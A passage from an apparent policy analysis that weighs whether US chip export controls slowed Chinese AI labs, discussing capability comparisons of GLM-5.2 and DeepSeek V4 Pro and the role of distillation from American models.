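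Critics see the same progress as a failure of the controls. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, wrote that Z.AI had achieved something the controls were "specifically designed to prevent", after tests in which GLM-5.2 found software flaws about as well as Claude Mythos. Those tests covered a narrow skill, however, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model six months older. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

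A lag of this size does not settle the argument, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls or without distillation. Anthropic's defense is also weak because, if Chinese companies can make up for missing chips with answers from American models, the controls achieve less while those answers are available, even if Chinese engineering contributed nothing. Distilling also takes fewer of the distiller's chips than Anthropic implies, because Claude's answers are generated on Anthropic's chips.

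Moonshot reportedly expects a long delay if it loses the chips it rents abroad. This is better evidence for the controls, but it also suggests that Moonshot's progress depends heavily on computing power, which weakens the claim that distillation explains how Chinese companies kept up.
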